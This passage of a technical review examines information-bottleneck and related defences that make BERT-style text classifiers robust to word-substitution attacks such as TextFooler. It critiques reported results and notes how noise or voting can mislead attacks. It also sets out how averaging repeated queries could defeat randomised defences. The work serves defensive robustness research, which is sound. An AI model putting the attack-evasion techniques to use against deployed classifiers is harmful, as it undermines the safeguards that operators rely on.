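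The models must therefore have differed. Zhang and colleagues implemented all the competing methods themselves and trained them for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on AG News. They don't specify whether their InfoBERT included adversarial training, which settings it used, or how large the perturbations were. Li and colleagues more than doubled PGD's accuracy by changing just one limit, which suggests that such choices can matter a lot.

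The query counts in the later study are also odd. TextFooler used an average of 314 queries against the undefended BERT and only 173 against InfoBERT, although it failed far more often against InfoBERT. A failed attack normally takes more queries, because the program keeps trying words until it runs out of options. In Li and colleagues' tests, TextFooler used 317 queries against BERT and 370 against InfoBERT. One possible explanation is that the attack limits differed between models in the later study.

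The 65.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that InfoBERT is twice as robust as Li and colleagues found. The two teams do agree that InfoBERT is less robust than FreeLB on IMDB.

Zhang and colleagues' results on SST-2 are less extreme. InfoBERT scored 31.5% under TextFooler, compared with 25.3% for ordinary BERT and 29.5% for FreeLB. Without the limit on changed words, the scores fell to 9.5% for InfoBERT, 5.6% for BERT and 8.1% for FreeLB.

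### AdvGLUE

Five of InfoBERT's seven authors, including its first author, also worked on AdvGLUE, the set of human-checked adversarial texts. InfoBERT's poor results there are therefore unlikely to be due to a careless or unsympathetic reimplementation. The table gives scores for large models, with two test sets for MNLI and both accuracy and F1 for QQP.

| Test | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, InfoBERT | RoBERTa, FreeLB | RoBERTa, SMART | BERT, ordinary | BERT, SMART |
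|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.52 | 47.61 | 61.69 | 50.92 | 33.03 | 25.21 |
| MNLI, first set | 50.78 | 50.39 | 31.59 | 45.56 | 28.72 | 26.89 |
| MNLI, second set | 39.62 | 41.26 | 27.60 | 36.07 | 27.05 | 23.32 |
| RTE | 45.39 | 39.47 | 62.17 | 70.39 | 40.46 | 38.16 |
| QNLI | 52.48 | 54.86 | 62.29 | 52.17 | 39.77 | 34.61 |
| QQP, accuracy | 57.11 | 49.29 | 42.18 | 64.22 | 37.91 | 36.49 |
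| QQP, F1 | 41.80 | 35.54 | 31.07 | 44.28 | 16.56 | 20.24 |
| AdvGLUE average | 50.21 | 46.04 | 50.47 | 53.71 | 33.68 | 30.29 |
| Ordinary GLUE | 91.44 | 89.06 | 92.28 | 92.62 | 85.76 | 85.70 |

InfoBERT scored 4.2 points below ordinary RoBERTa on the adversarial texts and 2.4 points below it on ordinary GLUE. Wang and colleagues tried several settings for InfoBERT and reported its best accuracy on the AdvGLUE test set. This favours InfoBERT, so its true average may be lower.

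No defence was reliably better. SMART helped RoBERTa but hurt BERT. FreeLB averaged almost the same as ordinary RoBERTa, but did 17 points better on RTE and up to 19 points worse on MNLI.

Of the benchmark's eleven categories, InfoBERT's largest gain was on the StressTest examples, which require reasoning about numbers and quantities. It scored 42.27%, compared with 28.35% for both ordinary RoBERTa and SMART, and 23.71% for FreeLB. InfoBERT got 82 of the 194 examples right, and ordinary RoBERTa got 55. That gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce in a single category, but chance is more likely to produce one such gap somewhere among eleven.

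InfoBERT also did better than ordinary RoBERTa on the examples adapted from adversarial SQuAD, which fits its earlier success with distractors, but it answered only five more of the 57 correctly (25 against 20). On ANLI examples it did slightly worse, with 28 of 193 correct against 32. On texts with added web addresses or irrelevant true statements, it scored 31.49%, compared with 41.89% for ordinary RoBERTa. It also scored 1 to 2 points below ordinary RoBERTa on the texts produced by each of TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

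### A 2025 re-test

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested InfoBERT while evaluating their own defence. They trained BERT-base on six datasets and attacked every text in each test set directly, with default attack settings. SUBJ is used to classify sentences as subjective or objective, CR contains customer reviews, and SICK is used for inference between pairs of sentences. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, with clean accuracy in the last column.

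| Dataset | No defence | PGD | FreeLB | InfoBERT | Clean, no defence / InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.32% | 12.63% | 10.76% | 8.29% | 92.09% / 91.93% |
| SUBJ | 25.30% | 46.90% | 44.40% | 35.65% | 97.40% / 97.41% |
| CR | 3.99% | 14.63% | 11.70% | 10.11% | 92.28% / 94.15% |
| MR | 5.35% | 11.35% | 7.32% | 8.26% | 85.64% / 86.59% |
| MRPC | 2.32% | 9.86% | 11.48% | 5.22% | 84.40% / 85.91% |
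| SICK | 20.81% | 37.18% | 28.05% | 26.97% | 86.93% / 88.73% |

InfoBERT beat the undefended model on all six datasets, by 2.0 to 10.4 points, and also did so under TextBugger and PWWS. Its clean accuracy was about the same or slightly higher, so the benefit seems real, with almost no loss of accuracy. But under TextFooler, FreeLB did better than InfoBERT on every dataset except MR, and PGD did better on all six. InfoBERT's 2.0-point gain on SST-2 is close to the 3.9 points Zhang and colleagues found with no limit on the number of changed words.

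InfoBERT also lost its advantage in training time in the 2025 tests, which gave PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT five gradient steps each and timed them on MRPC. InfoBERT took 3.8 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, PGD 3.3 times and FreeLB 2.6 times. The original paper reports that InfoBERT trains in a third to a half less time than FreeLB, but only for InfoBERT without adversarial training.

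## What other information-theoretic methods have been tried on text?

Most later methods moved the bottleneck from the word embeddings to BERT's output. One of them added a narrow random layer in front of the classifier, which raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 0.8% to 52.2%. A second team later found a similar gain. Other methods are designed to keep more information instead of less, or split BERT's output into a robust and a non-robust part. In the newest splitting method, most of the gain remained when its developers removed the split and kept only the classification loss and random noise.

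### A bottleneck after BERT's last layer

InfoBERT penalises each word's embedding before attention adds any context. Zhang and colleagues object that words mean different things in different combinations, so the embeddings alone can't express the meaning of a sentence. "Unpredictable", for example, is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about its sound quality.

They instead insert a layer between BERT's output and the classifier. It turns the output into a probability distribution over a shorter vector $T$, which has 100 numbers for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB. The loss is

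$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(t \mid x)\,\|\,q(t)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and $q$ is a Gaussian. This is the upper bound of Alemi and colleagues, except that training also adjusts the mean and spread of $q$. If every vector shifts by the same amount, $q$ can follow, so the shift no longer raises the penalty. But moving $q$ only tightens the bound. The penalty removes information only to the extent that it changes the layer's own output.

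The table shows accuracy for ordinary BERT, BERT with the layer, and BERT with both the layer and FreeLB. The attacks could change at most 15% of the words, and $\beta$ was 0.1.

| Dataset | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2 / 93.3 / 94.1% | 25.3 / 37.6 / 40.4% | 35.3 / 46.5 / 48.1% | 20.7 / 32.9 / 33.3% | 39.2 / 48.4 / 51.6% |
| AG News | 94.5 / 94.2 / 94.4% | 9.1 / 68.6 / 70.8% | 42.2 / 70.8 / 73.4% | 13.3 / 60.7 / 64.0% | 25.3 / 70.0 / 71.6% |
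| IMDB | 91.5 / 91.5 / 92.4% | 0.8 / 52.2 / 64.3% | 5.7 / 58.7 / 69.2% | 0.1 / 38.7 / 52.7% | 24.3 / 64.3 / 71.3% |

The layer barely reduced accuracy on clean text. On its own, it outperformed every rival defence in most of these tests, though TA-VAT did slightly better under BERT-Attack on AG News and IMDB. Combining the layer with FreeLB gave the best results in every test. On SST-2, with no limit on how many words TextFooler could change, accuracy was 5.6% for ordinary BERT, 21.1% with the layer, and 23.3% with both the layer and FreeLB.

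Zhang and colleagues tested how much sentiment words support the correct label, and the layer raised the total from −7.9% to 4.6%. They take this as evidence that the layer finds robust features. But accuracy on the same texts also rose, from 2.7% to 37.1%, which would probably raise the total by itself.

### Which layer to compress

Zhang and colleagues tested the layer's position by attaching it to the outputs of different BERT layers and adding its loss to the training. The higher they attached it, the better the model did on both clean and attacked text.

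This supports compressing after BERT has processed the context, but it isn't a direct test of InfoBERT. The added loss includes cross-entropy, so it trains the attached layer to predict the label from what BERT has computed so far. BERT has done little processing by the early layers, and training them to classify could damage the whole model, which would explain why clean accuracy fell too. InfoBERT doesn't require the label to be predicted directly from the embeddings.

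### Penalty strength and width

On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues increased $\beta$ from 0 to 6 with the width fixed at 100, and accuracy under TextFooler rose and then fell. They suggest that a moderate penalty removes non-robust features, while a strong one removes robust features as well. Two-dimensional plots of $T$ are consistent with a strong penalty removing robust features. At $\beta = 1$ the positive and negative reviews form two clear clusters, at 5 the clusters are close together, and at 10 the boundary between them is unclear and clean accuracy drops sharply.

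In theory, ignoring the text is already the best solution at $\beta = 1$, so it is odd that the model works at all at that value. Either the program scales the penalty down, for instance by averaging it over the 100 numbers, or training stops well short of the optimum. In both cases, $\beta$ is not the actual exchange rate between prediction loss and bits of information.

At $\beta = 0$ the penalty disappears, and the layer becomes an ordinary linear layer with 100 outputs. This case shows the effect of the narrow width without the compression. Zhang and colleagues report that robustness rises as $\beta$ increases from zero, so the penalty itself seems to help. But they plot the results without stating the numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the total gain comes from the penalty and how much from the width.

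Among ten layer widths from 50 to 600, smaller ones gave better accuracy under attack with little loss of clean accuracy, until the layer became too narrow and robustness dropped. A narrow layer restricts how many directions in BERT's output can affect the prediction, but it doesn't necessarily carry less information, since a single number with unlimited precision could encode a whole review. So if narrowing the layer is enough to make a model more robust, that isn't evidence for the information bottleneck.

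### Better generalisation without much robustness

Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, had already used a similar bottleneck for a different problem, fine-tuning language models on small datasets. Pretrained models extract many features, most of them irrelevant to any one task, and with few examples a model can easily learn to rely on accidental patterns. They found that the bottleneck reduced this overfitting and made the sentence representations more robust to biases in the data.

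The method helps much less against adversarial attacks. Zhao and Mao (2022) tested it with BERT on three datasets in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 5.0% on MR, from 4.4% to 5.6% on SST-2 and from 1.7% to 2.2% on SNLI. Under DeepWordBug, accuracy on MR fell from 15.3% to 13.6%.

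One possible reason is that overfitting comes from patterns that hold only in the training examples, while attacks can exploit fragile cues that may also hold in new reviews, such as "highly" before "recommend". A model that generalises better could still rely on these cues. The penalty may also have been too weak. Zhao and Mao tried values of $\beta$ from 0.00001 to 0.01, the largest of which is a tenth of the value that Zhang and colleagues used, although the two programs may scale the penalty differently.

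Several later methods also aim mainly at generalisation. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Probabilistic Coding*, merged the random representation and the classifier into one module and added a regulariser that spreads the classes evenly. They report better results on 12 language tasks and more resistance to wrong labels in the training data. *Structural Entropy Guided Probabilistic Coding* (2024) adds a regulariser that accounts for relations between training examples. Resistance to wrong training labels differs from resistance to altered inputs, so these gains are little evidence of robustness to TextFooler.

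### Splitting the representation in two

Zhao and Mao designed disentangled text representation learning (DTRL) to explicitly separate robust features from non-robust ones. The method needs adversarial texts in advance, so they attacked ordinary BERT models with TextFooler and DeepWordBug. This produced about 17,000 altered texts from the MR training set and 111,000 from SST-2.

Two small encoder networks then convert BERT's sentence vector into a robust part $T_r$ and a non-robust part $T_n$, each with 24 or 32 numbers. A task classifier predicts the label $Y$ from $T_r$, and a domain classifier predicts the domain label $D$, natural or adversarial, from $T_n$. A discriminator receives pairs of parts and predicts whether both came from the same text. The encoders are trained to make same-text pairs indistinguishable from pairs from different texts, which would mean that the two parts share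 no information.

The derivation starts from the variation of information,

$$\mathrm{VI}(U;V) = H(U) + H(V) - 2I(U;V),$$

which counts the information that each variable has and the other lacks. It obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance, so

$$\mathrm{VI}(X;T_r) + \mathrm{VI}(X;T_n) - \mathrm{VI}(T_r;T_n) \ge 0.$$

Zhao and Mao treat this difference as the degree of disentanglement and take zero to mean that the text's information divides completely between the two parts, but the difference can be zero without any separation. Suppose a text consists of two independent bits. The difference is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ if $T_r$ keeps the first bit and $T_n$ the second, but it is also $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$ if both parts copy the whole text. When each part depends only on the text, the difference is twice the information missing from the two parts combined, so it measures lost information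 rather than overlap.

The separation comes from the next step, which replaces the information about the text with information about the two labels. DTRL minimises

$$I(T_r;T_n) - I(T_r;Y) - I(T_n;D).$$

If the first bit is the task label and the second is the domain label, the clean split scores $0 - 1 - 1 = -2$ and the double copy scores $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, so training now pushes the model toward the split.

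Zhao and Mao acknowledge that their approximations make the bound loose. The label terms are loose because $T_r$ might carry 50 bits about the text but can carry at most 1 bit about a balanced two-way label. Their estimate of the overlap isn't tight either, and small training batches made the model less robust and less stable.

The table gives accuracy under DeepWordBug and TextFooler. "Added texts" means ordinary training on the adversarial texts with their original labels.

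| Dataset | Clean, BERT / DTRL | BERT | Added texts | DTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.5% / 87.0% | 15.3% / 4.4% | 16.6% / 7.1% | 35.0% / 19.3% |
| SST-2 | 92.4% / 92.2% | 17.7% / 4.4% | 24.4% / 8.3% | 40.8% / 17.8% |
| SNLI | 89.1% / 89.7% | 6.6% / 1.7% | 17.0% / 5.1% | 24.1% / 14.6% |

DTRL gains far more from the adversarial texts than ordinary training does, but this result is for the two attacks that produced its training data. On SST-2, it gained only 1.8 points under each of three other attacks, including TextBugger, and 8.0 under PWWS. On MR, the gains ranged from 1.9 to 18.9 points. The scores are probably a little high for every method, because Zhao and Mao selected models by test-set accuracy.

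The domain label also limits what DTRL can learn, because signs of tampering, such as rare words and awkward phrasing, differ from fragile cues. For example, the word "highly" in an ordinary review isn't a sign of tampering, but an attacker can still exploit it.

### A split without adversarial texts

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense*, keep the two-part design but train on unaltered text alone. Their method, DisIB, minimises

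$$-I(Y;T_r) - I(X;T_n,Y) + I(T_n;T_r).$$

The first term trains the robust part, $T_r$, to predict the label. The second trains another network to reconstruct the text from $T_n$ and the true label. Since the label is already given, $T_n$ only has to supply the remaining information. Reconstructing words is difficult, so the network instead predicts the average of the text's embeddings, which doesn't record word order. A discriminator again reduces the overlap between $T_r$ and $T_n$. After training, the model uses only $T_r$ to classify texts.

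This sorts information only by whether it concerns the label, so a fragile but predictive cue can still end up in the "robust" part.

Xu and colleagues compared DisIB with DTRL and with the bottleneck layer. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defence | AG News | SST-2 | MR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| DTRL | 69.5% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 42.7% |
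| Bottleneck layer | 70.8% | 24.2% | 20.6% | 57.4% |
| Bottleneck layer and FreeLB | 76.0% | 23.9% | 30.4% | 54.5% |
| DisIB | 78.0% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 71.6% |
| DisIB and FreeLB | 87.7% | 45.7% | 42.4% | 84.6% |

The bottleneck layer's SST-2 score is close to the 21.1% that Zhang and colleagues reported without a limit on changed words, and the layer beat DTRL on all four datasets without using any adversarial data. Adding FreeLB helped on AG News and MR but not on SST-2 or IMDB.

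The layer also failed on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where its accuracy on AG News was 43.5% on clean text and 3.8% under TextFooler. DisIB scored 78.2% under the same attack. Xu and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended, which may not have suited the smaller model. With RoBERTa, the two methods were almost equal under attack, at 75.5% for the layer and 75.9% for DisIB.

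In an ablation, Xu and colleagues measured how DisIB performed with parts of it removed. The dataset was probably SST-2, since the full method's scores closely match its SST-2 scores. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy was 37.4% for the full method, 32.4% without the reconstruction network and 32.9% without the discriminator. With both of these and the non-robust part removed, it was 34.9%.

That last model has only an encoder, random noise and a classifier, trained with cross-entropy. Under the same attacks on SST-2, ordinary BERT averaged 15.8% and the bottleneck layer averaged 31.9%. The simpler model therefore achieves almost nine-tenths of DisIB's gain without any term that separates or compresses information. Its noise, with a standard deviation of 30, may limit information by masking small details, but nothing in the loss prevents the encoder from producing larger vectors to overcome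 it.

### Keeping more information instead

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, took almost the opposite approach. They argue that adversarial training makes a model forget general knowledge of language from pretraining that would have helped it resist attacks. They write that restricting information may help a model ignore misleading features, but may also make it ignore robust ones.

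Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. If $P$ is the frozen copy's representation of a text and $T$ is that of the model in training, RIFT maximises

$$I(T;Y,P) = I(T;Y) + I(T;P \mid Y).$$

RIFT uses cross-entropy for the first term and InfoNCE for the second. The model in training receives an adversarial version of a text, the frozen copy receives the original, and a scoring network must match the two among other texts with the same label. Using only texts with the same label avoids a conflict, because InfoNCE spreads representations apart while classification needs to group them by label. Without this restriction, accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack fell from 77.2% to 76.1%.

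Dong and colleagues added RIFT to ASCC, a defence that trains on blends of synonyms. With BERT on IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack was 38.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, 74.8% for ASCC alone and 77.2% with RIFT added. On SNLI, adding RIFT raised accuracy under attack from 75.7% to 77.5%. Most of the robustness therefore comes from adversarial training, and RIFT's retention of information adds about 2 points. ASCC alone reduced clean accuracy on IMDB to 78.1%, far below BERT's usual 92% or so, and adding RIFT brought it to 78.3%.

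The best setting kept only some of the pretrained information. On IMDB, tripling the weight of the second term lowered accuracy under the genetic attack to 76.2%, probably because training then focused too little on the task.

*Representation Learning with Conditional Information Flow Maximization* (2024) also increases the information a representation carries about the text and the label, then removes only features it treats as redundant and harmful. It reports better results on 13 language benchmarks. Compressing information and retaining it can thus both improve on ordinary fine-tuning, so an improvement alone doesn't show which principle is right.

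### How the methods differ

| Method | Where it acts | Bound or estimate | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | Word embeddings; links selected words to the sentence vector | CLUB (upper), InfoNCE (lower) | Optional |
| Bottleneck layer, Zhang and colleagues | Between BERT's output and the classifier | Variational upper bound with an adjustable Gaussian | Optional |
| Bottleneck fine-tuning, Mahabadi and colleagues | Sentence representation | Variational upper bound | No |
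| DTRL | Two parts of the sentence vector | Classifier lower bounds; discriminator estimate of the overlap | Yes, made in advance |
| DisIB | Two encoded parts of the text | Classifier and reconstruction lower bounds; discriminator estimate of the overlap | Optional |
| RIFT | Final representation, compared with a frozen pretrained model | InfoNCE (lower), conditional on the label | Yes, made during training |

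## Do the gains come from compressing information?

The experiments so far don't show that compression is what makes bottleneck models harder to attack. In image recognition, much of the apparent robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. In text, an attack can fail because random noise or voting hides the effect of each word, and many bottleneck layers add random noise. A 2025 defence called PuRe beats InfoBERT by a wide margin without a compression penalty, so other changes to a model's vectors can produce similar gains.

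### Image classifiers under stronger attacks

Korshunova and colleagues re-tested bottleneck image classifiers in 2021. One of the researchers, Alexander Alemi, had co-written the paper that introduced the variational bottleneck. They first trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. $T$ had 256 numbers, and the classifier averaged its predictions over 12 random draws of $T$.

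Under the single-step gradient attack from 2014, the bottleneck classifiers were far more accurate than ordinary networks, but the attack had missed adversarial examples that certainly existed. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the strongest version of the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on identical images, which gives about 10% accuracy for ten digits, yet some bottleneck classifiers scored higher than that under this attack.

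Researchers call it gradient obfuscation when a model looks robust because its gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. A common check is to repeat the attack from different random starting points and count it as successful if any attempt works. Korshunova and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent, using 40 steps and a limit of 0.2 on the change to each pixel. The accuracy of the bottleneck classifiers fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. With a limit of 0.1, the classifiers were less robust than an ordinary network after enough restarts.

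The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were less clear. The main method was the conditional entropy bottleneck, which compares $T$ with a separate Gaussian for each label and so does not penalise information about the label. Under a standard 20-step attack with one start, some undefended networks beat the 45.8% accuracy reported for a well-known adversarially trained network. Korshunova and colleagues then ran stronger attacks, with up to 200 steps and 10 restarts. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero, while the bottleneck networks varied widely between random seeds, with the best scoring 15.8%.

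Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around several images for that best network and found it almost flat, which leaves a gradient attack little slope to follow. Adversarially trained networks usually have a smooth but sloping loss. They called their results inconclusive because they couldn't explain the variation between seeds, some of which might have come from attacks that were still too weak.

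In Korshunova and colleagues' two-feature test problem, the trained bottleneck relied partly on a fragile feature even though a robust one predicted the label perfectly. The robust feature's size ranges from 0 to 10, and the fragile one's is at most 1. An attacker who can move each feature by 1 can always reverse the fragile one, but can reverse the robust one only a tenth of the time. A classifier that used only the robust feature would therefore stay at least 90% accurate. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck's reliance on the fragile feature may come from the training algorithm, the approximate objective or the conflict between the objective's two terms.

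### How voting and noise mislead text attacks

TextFooler and similar attacks don't use gradients, so a flat loss affects them only if it also flattens the scores that guide them. Other features of a defence can also hide those scores. The clearest example is the voting experiment by Li and colleagues on AG News. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for SAFER and RanMASK with each way of combining the copies' predictions. Ordinary BERT scored 19.1% in the same test.

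| Defence | Clean accuracy | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden is barely more robust than ordinary BERT when it averages scores, but appears more than three times as robust when it votes. Hiding 5% of a 44-word news item removes about two words, so nearly all the masked copies get the same label. Replacing one word therefore rarely changes the vote, and TextFooler leaves a word unchanged when no synonym lowers the score. With 90% of the words hidden, the copies' labels vary more, so the attacker learns more from the vote and the apparent gain from voting is smaller.

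Random noise has a similar effect. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvFooler, which requires no training and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors at every layer of a finished model each time it classifies a text. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1% and lowered clean accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.9%. TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759. Adding the same noise to a model trained with InfoBERT raised its accuracy under attack from 25.3% to 51.7%, so the noise contributed more than InfoBERT's training did.

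AdvFooler works by adding noise that scrambles the attacker's ranking of words by importance. In one news item, the noise made "Yesterday" look more important than "Airlines", which had the highest score without noise. But Hoang and colleagues show that, for small amounts of noise, the average importance score stays the same. An attacker could therefore repeat each query and average the answers to recover roughly the original ranking. The researchers mention this attack but didn't test it.

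In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested the equivalent attack on images, against a defence that adds noise to a network's weights. Under a 10-step gradient attack, the noise raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the network's accuracy fell to 62.7%, below its accuracy without noise.

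This defence had passed a popular five-point checklist for gradient obfuscation. The checklist's warning signs include single-step attacks that beat multi-step ones and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. Popovic and colleagues conclude that passing the checklist doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

### A test for random bottleneck layers

A bottleneck layer that draws $T$ at random for every prediction could benefit from noise in the same way as AdvFooler. To find out, researchers could attack one trained model in three ways:

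1. Use one random draw per query, as an ordinary attack would.
2. Switch off the noise during the attack, so that the layer always outputs the mean of its distribution.
3. Keep the noise, but average the scores over many draws before the attack uses them.

They would then run each altered text through the original noisy model several times and record the most frequent answer. If the second or third attack lowered accuracy to about that of ordinary BERT, it would mean the noise had mostly been misleading the first attack.

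Suppose deleting a word lowers the correct label's probability by 0.02, but noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the attacker can't distinguish the word's effect from noise. Averaging 100 draws of each score reduces this to 0.007, which makes the effect fairly clear. That would raise the number of queries per text from 317 to 31,700, which is a lot but feasible for a few hundred short texts.

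Researchers should also adjust the model's temperature, because low confidence can hide the scores from an attack, just as high confidence can. When Raina and colleagues rescaled DeBERTa's scores so that every probability was very close to 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration barely changed that accuracy. When they then searched for the temperature that made the attack most successful, accuracy fell to 22.0%.

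Passing these tests would show that a bottleneck layer makes a model more robust, but compression might still not be the reason. To test that, researchers would also have to train several models with the same width but different penalties, measure how much information each one keeps, and check that the models that keep less resist the averaged attack better.

### Can anyone measure the compression?

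For a random layer, the compression penalty gives an upper bound on $I(X;T)$, the number of bits the layer carries about its input. Showing that ordinary BERT carries more requires a lower bound, which is much harder to obtain.

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2018 that, without assumptions about the distribution, any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information estimated from a sample can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose someone collects 100,000 texts and finds no repeats. A source of 10 billion equally likely texts, which has an entropy of about 33 bits, would produce no repeats about 60% of the time, so the sample can't rule it out. If a model's representation identifies each text exactly, $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of the source, so no method can guarantee that $I(X;T)$ is much more than 33 bits from this sample.

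A 20-word sentence with 5 bits of information per word carries 100 bits. A bottleneck could therefore cut this to 50 bits without anyone being able to prove the compression from the sample alone.

Networks without noise raise another problem, because the mutual information between their internal representations and a continuous input is often infinite. This problem was part of a long dispute over whether networks compress at all. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in 2017 that small networks first gain information about their input and later lose some of it, and linked this loss to good performance on new data. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found this loss in networks whose units level off for large inputs, but generally not in networks with the more common ReLU units, which performed just as well. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv rejected this result, blaming how Saxe and colleagues had estimated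 the information.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues later argued that such estimates mostly measure clustering. The usual method sorts each unit's values into bins. When inputs of the same class move close together, they fall into the same bins, and the estimate drops even if the network still distinguishes every input. The team added noise to their networks, which makes the true mutual information finite, and found that compression occurred when classes formed tight clusters. Clustering might well affect robustness, but in a network without noise it concerns the distances between vectors, much like InfoBERT's distance penalty.

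Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues identified a problem with the objective itself. If every text has one definite label, then for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$I(Y;T) - \beta I(X;T) \le (1-\beta)\,I(Y;T) \le (1-\beta)\,H(Y).$$

The first step holds because $I(Y;T)$ can't exceed $I(X;T)$. A representation that stores only the label reaches the upper limit, so it is the best solution for all these values of $\beta$. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, robustness rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased. The ideal objective can't explain a change within that range, so the change probably came from the approximations or from incomplete training.

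Recent measurements on language models don't settle whether the gains come from compression. In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to estimate how much information models retain about the text and the label. Models that read in both directions, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, retained more about both than models that read only from left to right. Kowsher and colleagues treat this as an advantage, which fits poorly with the idea that good representations keep as little information about the text as possible. But they measured performance on ordinary language tasks and didn't attack the models.

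They also describe an early phase in which information about the text rises and a later one in which it falls. But their procedure first rewards information about the text and then gradually shifts the reward to information about the label, so the procedure itself may partly produce this pattern. They scale their estimates by the number of directions in which the vectors vary substantially, so a change in how the vectors are spread could alter the reported figure even if the amount of information stayed the same.

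### PuRe and the geometry of the vectors

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang and colleagues introduced PuRe, which changes the final vectors of a text's word pieces before the classifier combines them. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$, PuRe finds the direction $v$ that accounts for the largest share of their squared length and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv)v^\top.$$

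For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1). An attention step with no adjustable parameters then mixes the vectors, and the model averages them into one vector for the whole text. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss and no adversarial examples, and takes only 1.2 times as long as usual.

The table gives results for BERT under TextFooler, with the best of the nine other defences in the comparison, including InfoBERT and AdvFooler.

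| Dataset | Clean, no defence / PuRe | No defence | Best other defence | PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1% / 90.9% | 6.3% | 18.1% (adversarial label smoothing) | 30.4% |
| SUBJ | 97.4% / 96.8% | 25.3% | 50.3% (TA-VAT) | 67.9% |
| CR | 92.3% / 88.8% | 4.0% | 15.2% (TA-VAT) | 37.2% |
| MR | 85.6% / 85.6% | 5.4% | 15.4% (adversarial label smoothing) | 25.9% |
| MRPC | 84.4% / 82.2% | 2.3% | 22.0% (DNE) | 17.2% |
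| SICK | 86.9% / 84.3% | 20.8% | 37.2% (PGD) | 38.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Frequent words such as "the" tend to line up with the dominant direction, and PuRe removes that direction, which spreads the vectors more evenly. They think this leaves an attacker fewer weak spots. They also describe PuRe as reducing information, but it removes only one of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, and the training loss doesn't limit how much information the others carry.

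The paper's ablations make the geometric explanation less convincing. On SST-2, removing the dominant direction without adding the new attention step gave 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler, only 4 points above ordinary BERT. The attention step alone gave 16.1%, and the two together gave 30.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the attention step and the interaction between the two.

Randomness may also contribute to PuRe's robustness. PuRe finds the dominant direction with a fast approximate method that uses random numbers. With an exact method, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unpredictability makes attacks harder, the same effect AdvFooler relies on. On MRPC, the exact method also reduced clean accuracy from 82.2% to 75.8%, so it may simply have produced a worse model. Attacking PuRe with its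 random numbers fixed, or with averaged scores, would help separate these explanations.

Lower dimension and a smoother loss could also explain the gains. Narrowing Zhang and colleagues' bottleneck layer made BERT more robust, up to a point. Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature flattens the loss, and they link this to the part of the gain that survives recalibration, but they haven't tested the explanation rigorously. If lower dimension explains the gains, a narrow layer with no noise or penalty should work about as well as a bottleneck. If smoothness explains them, directly penalising how fast the output changes should also work about as well.

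### The case for bottlenecks

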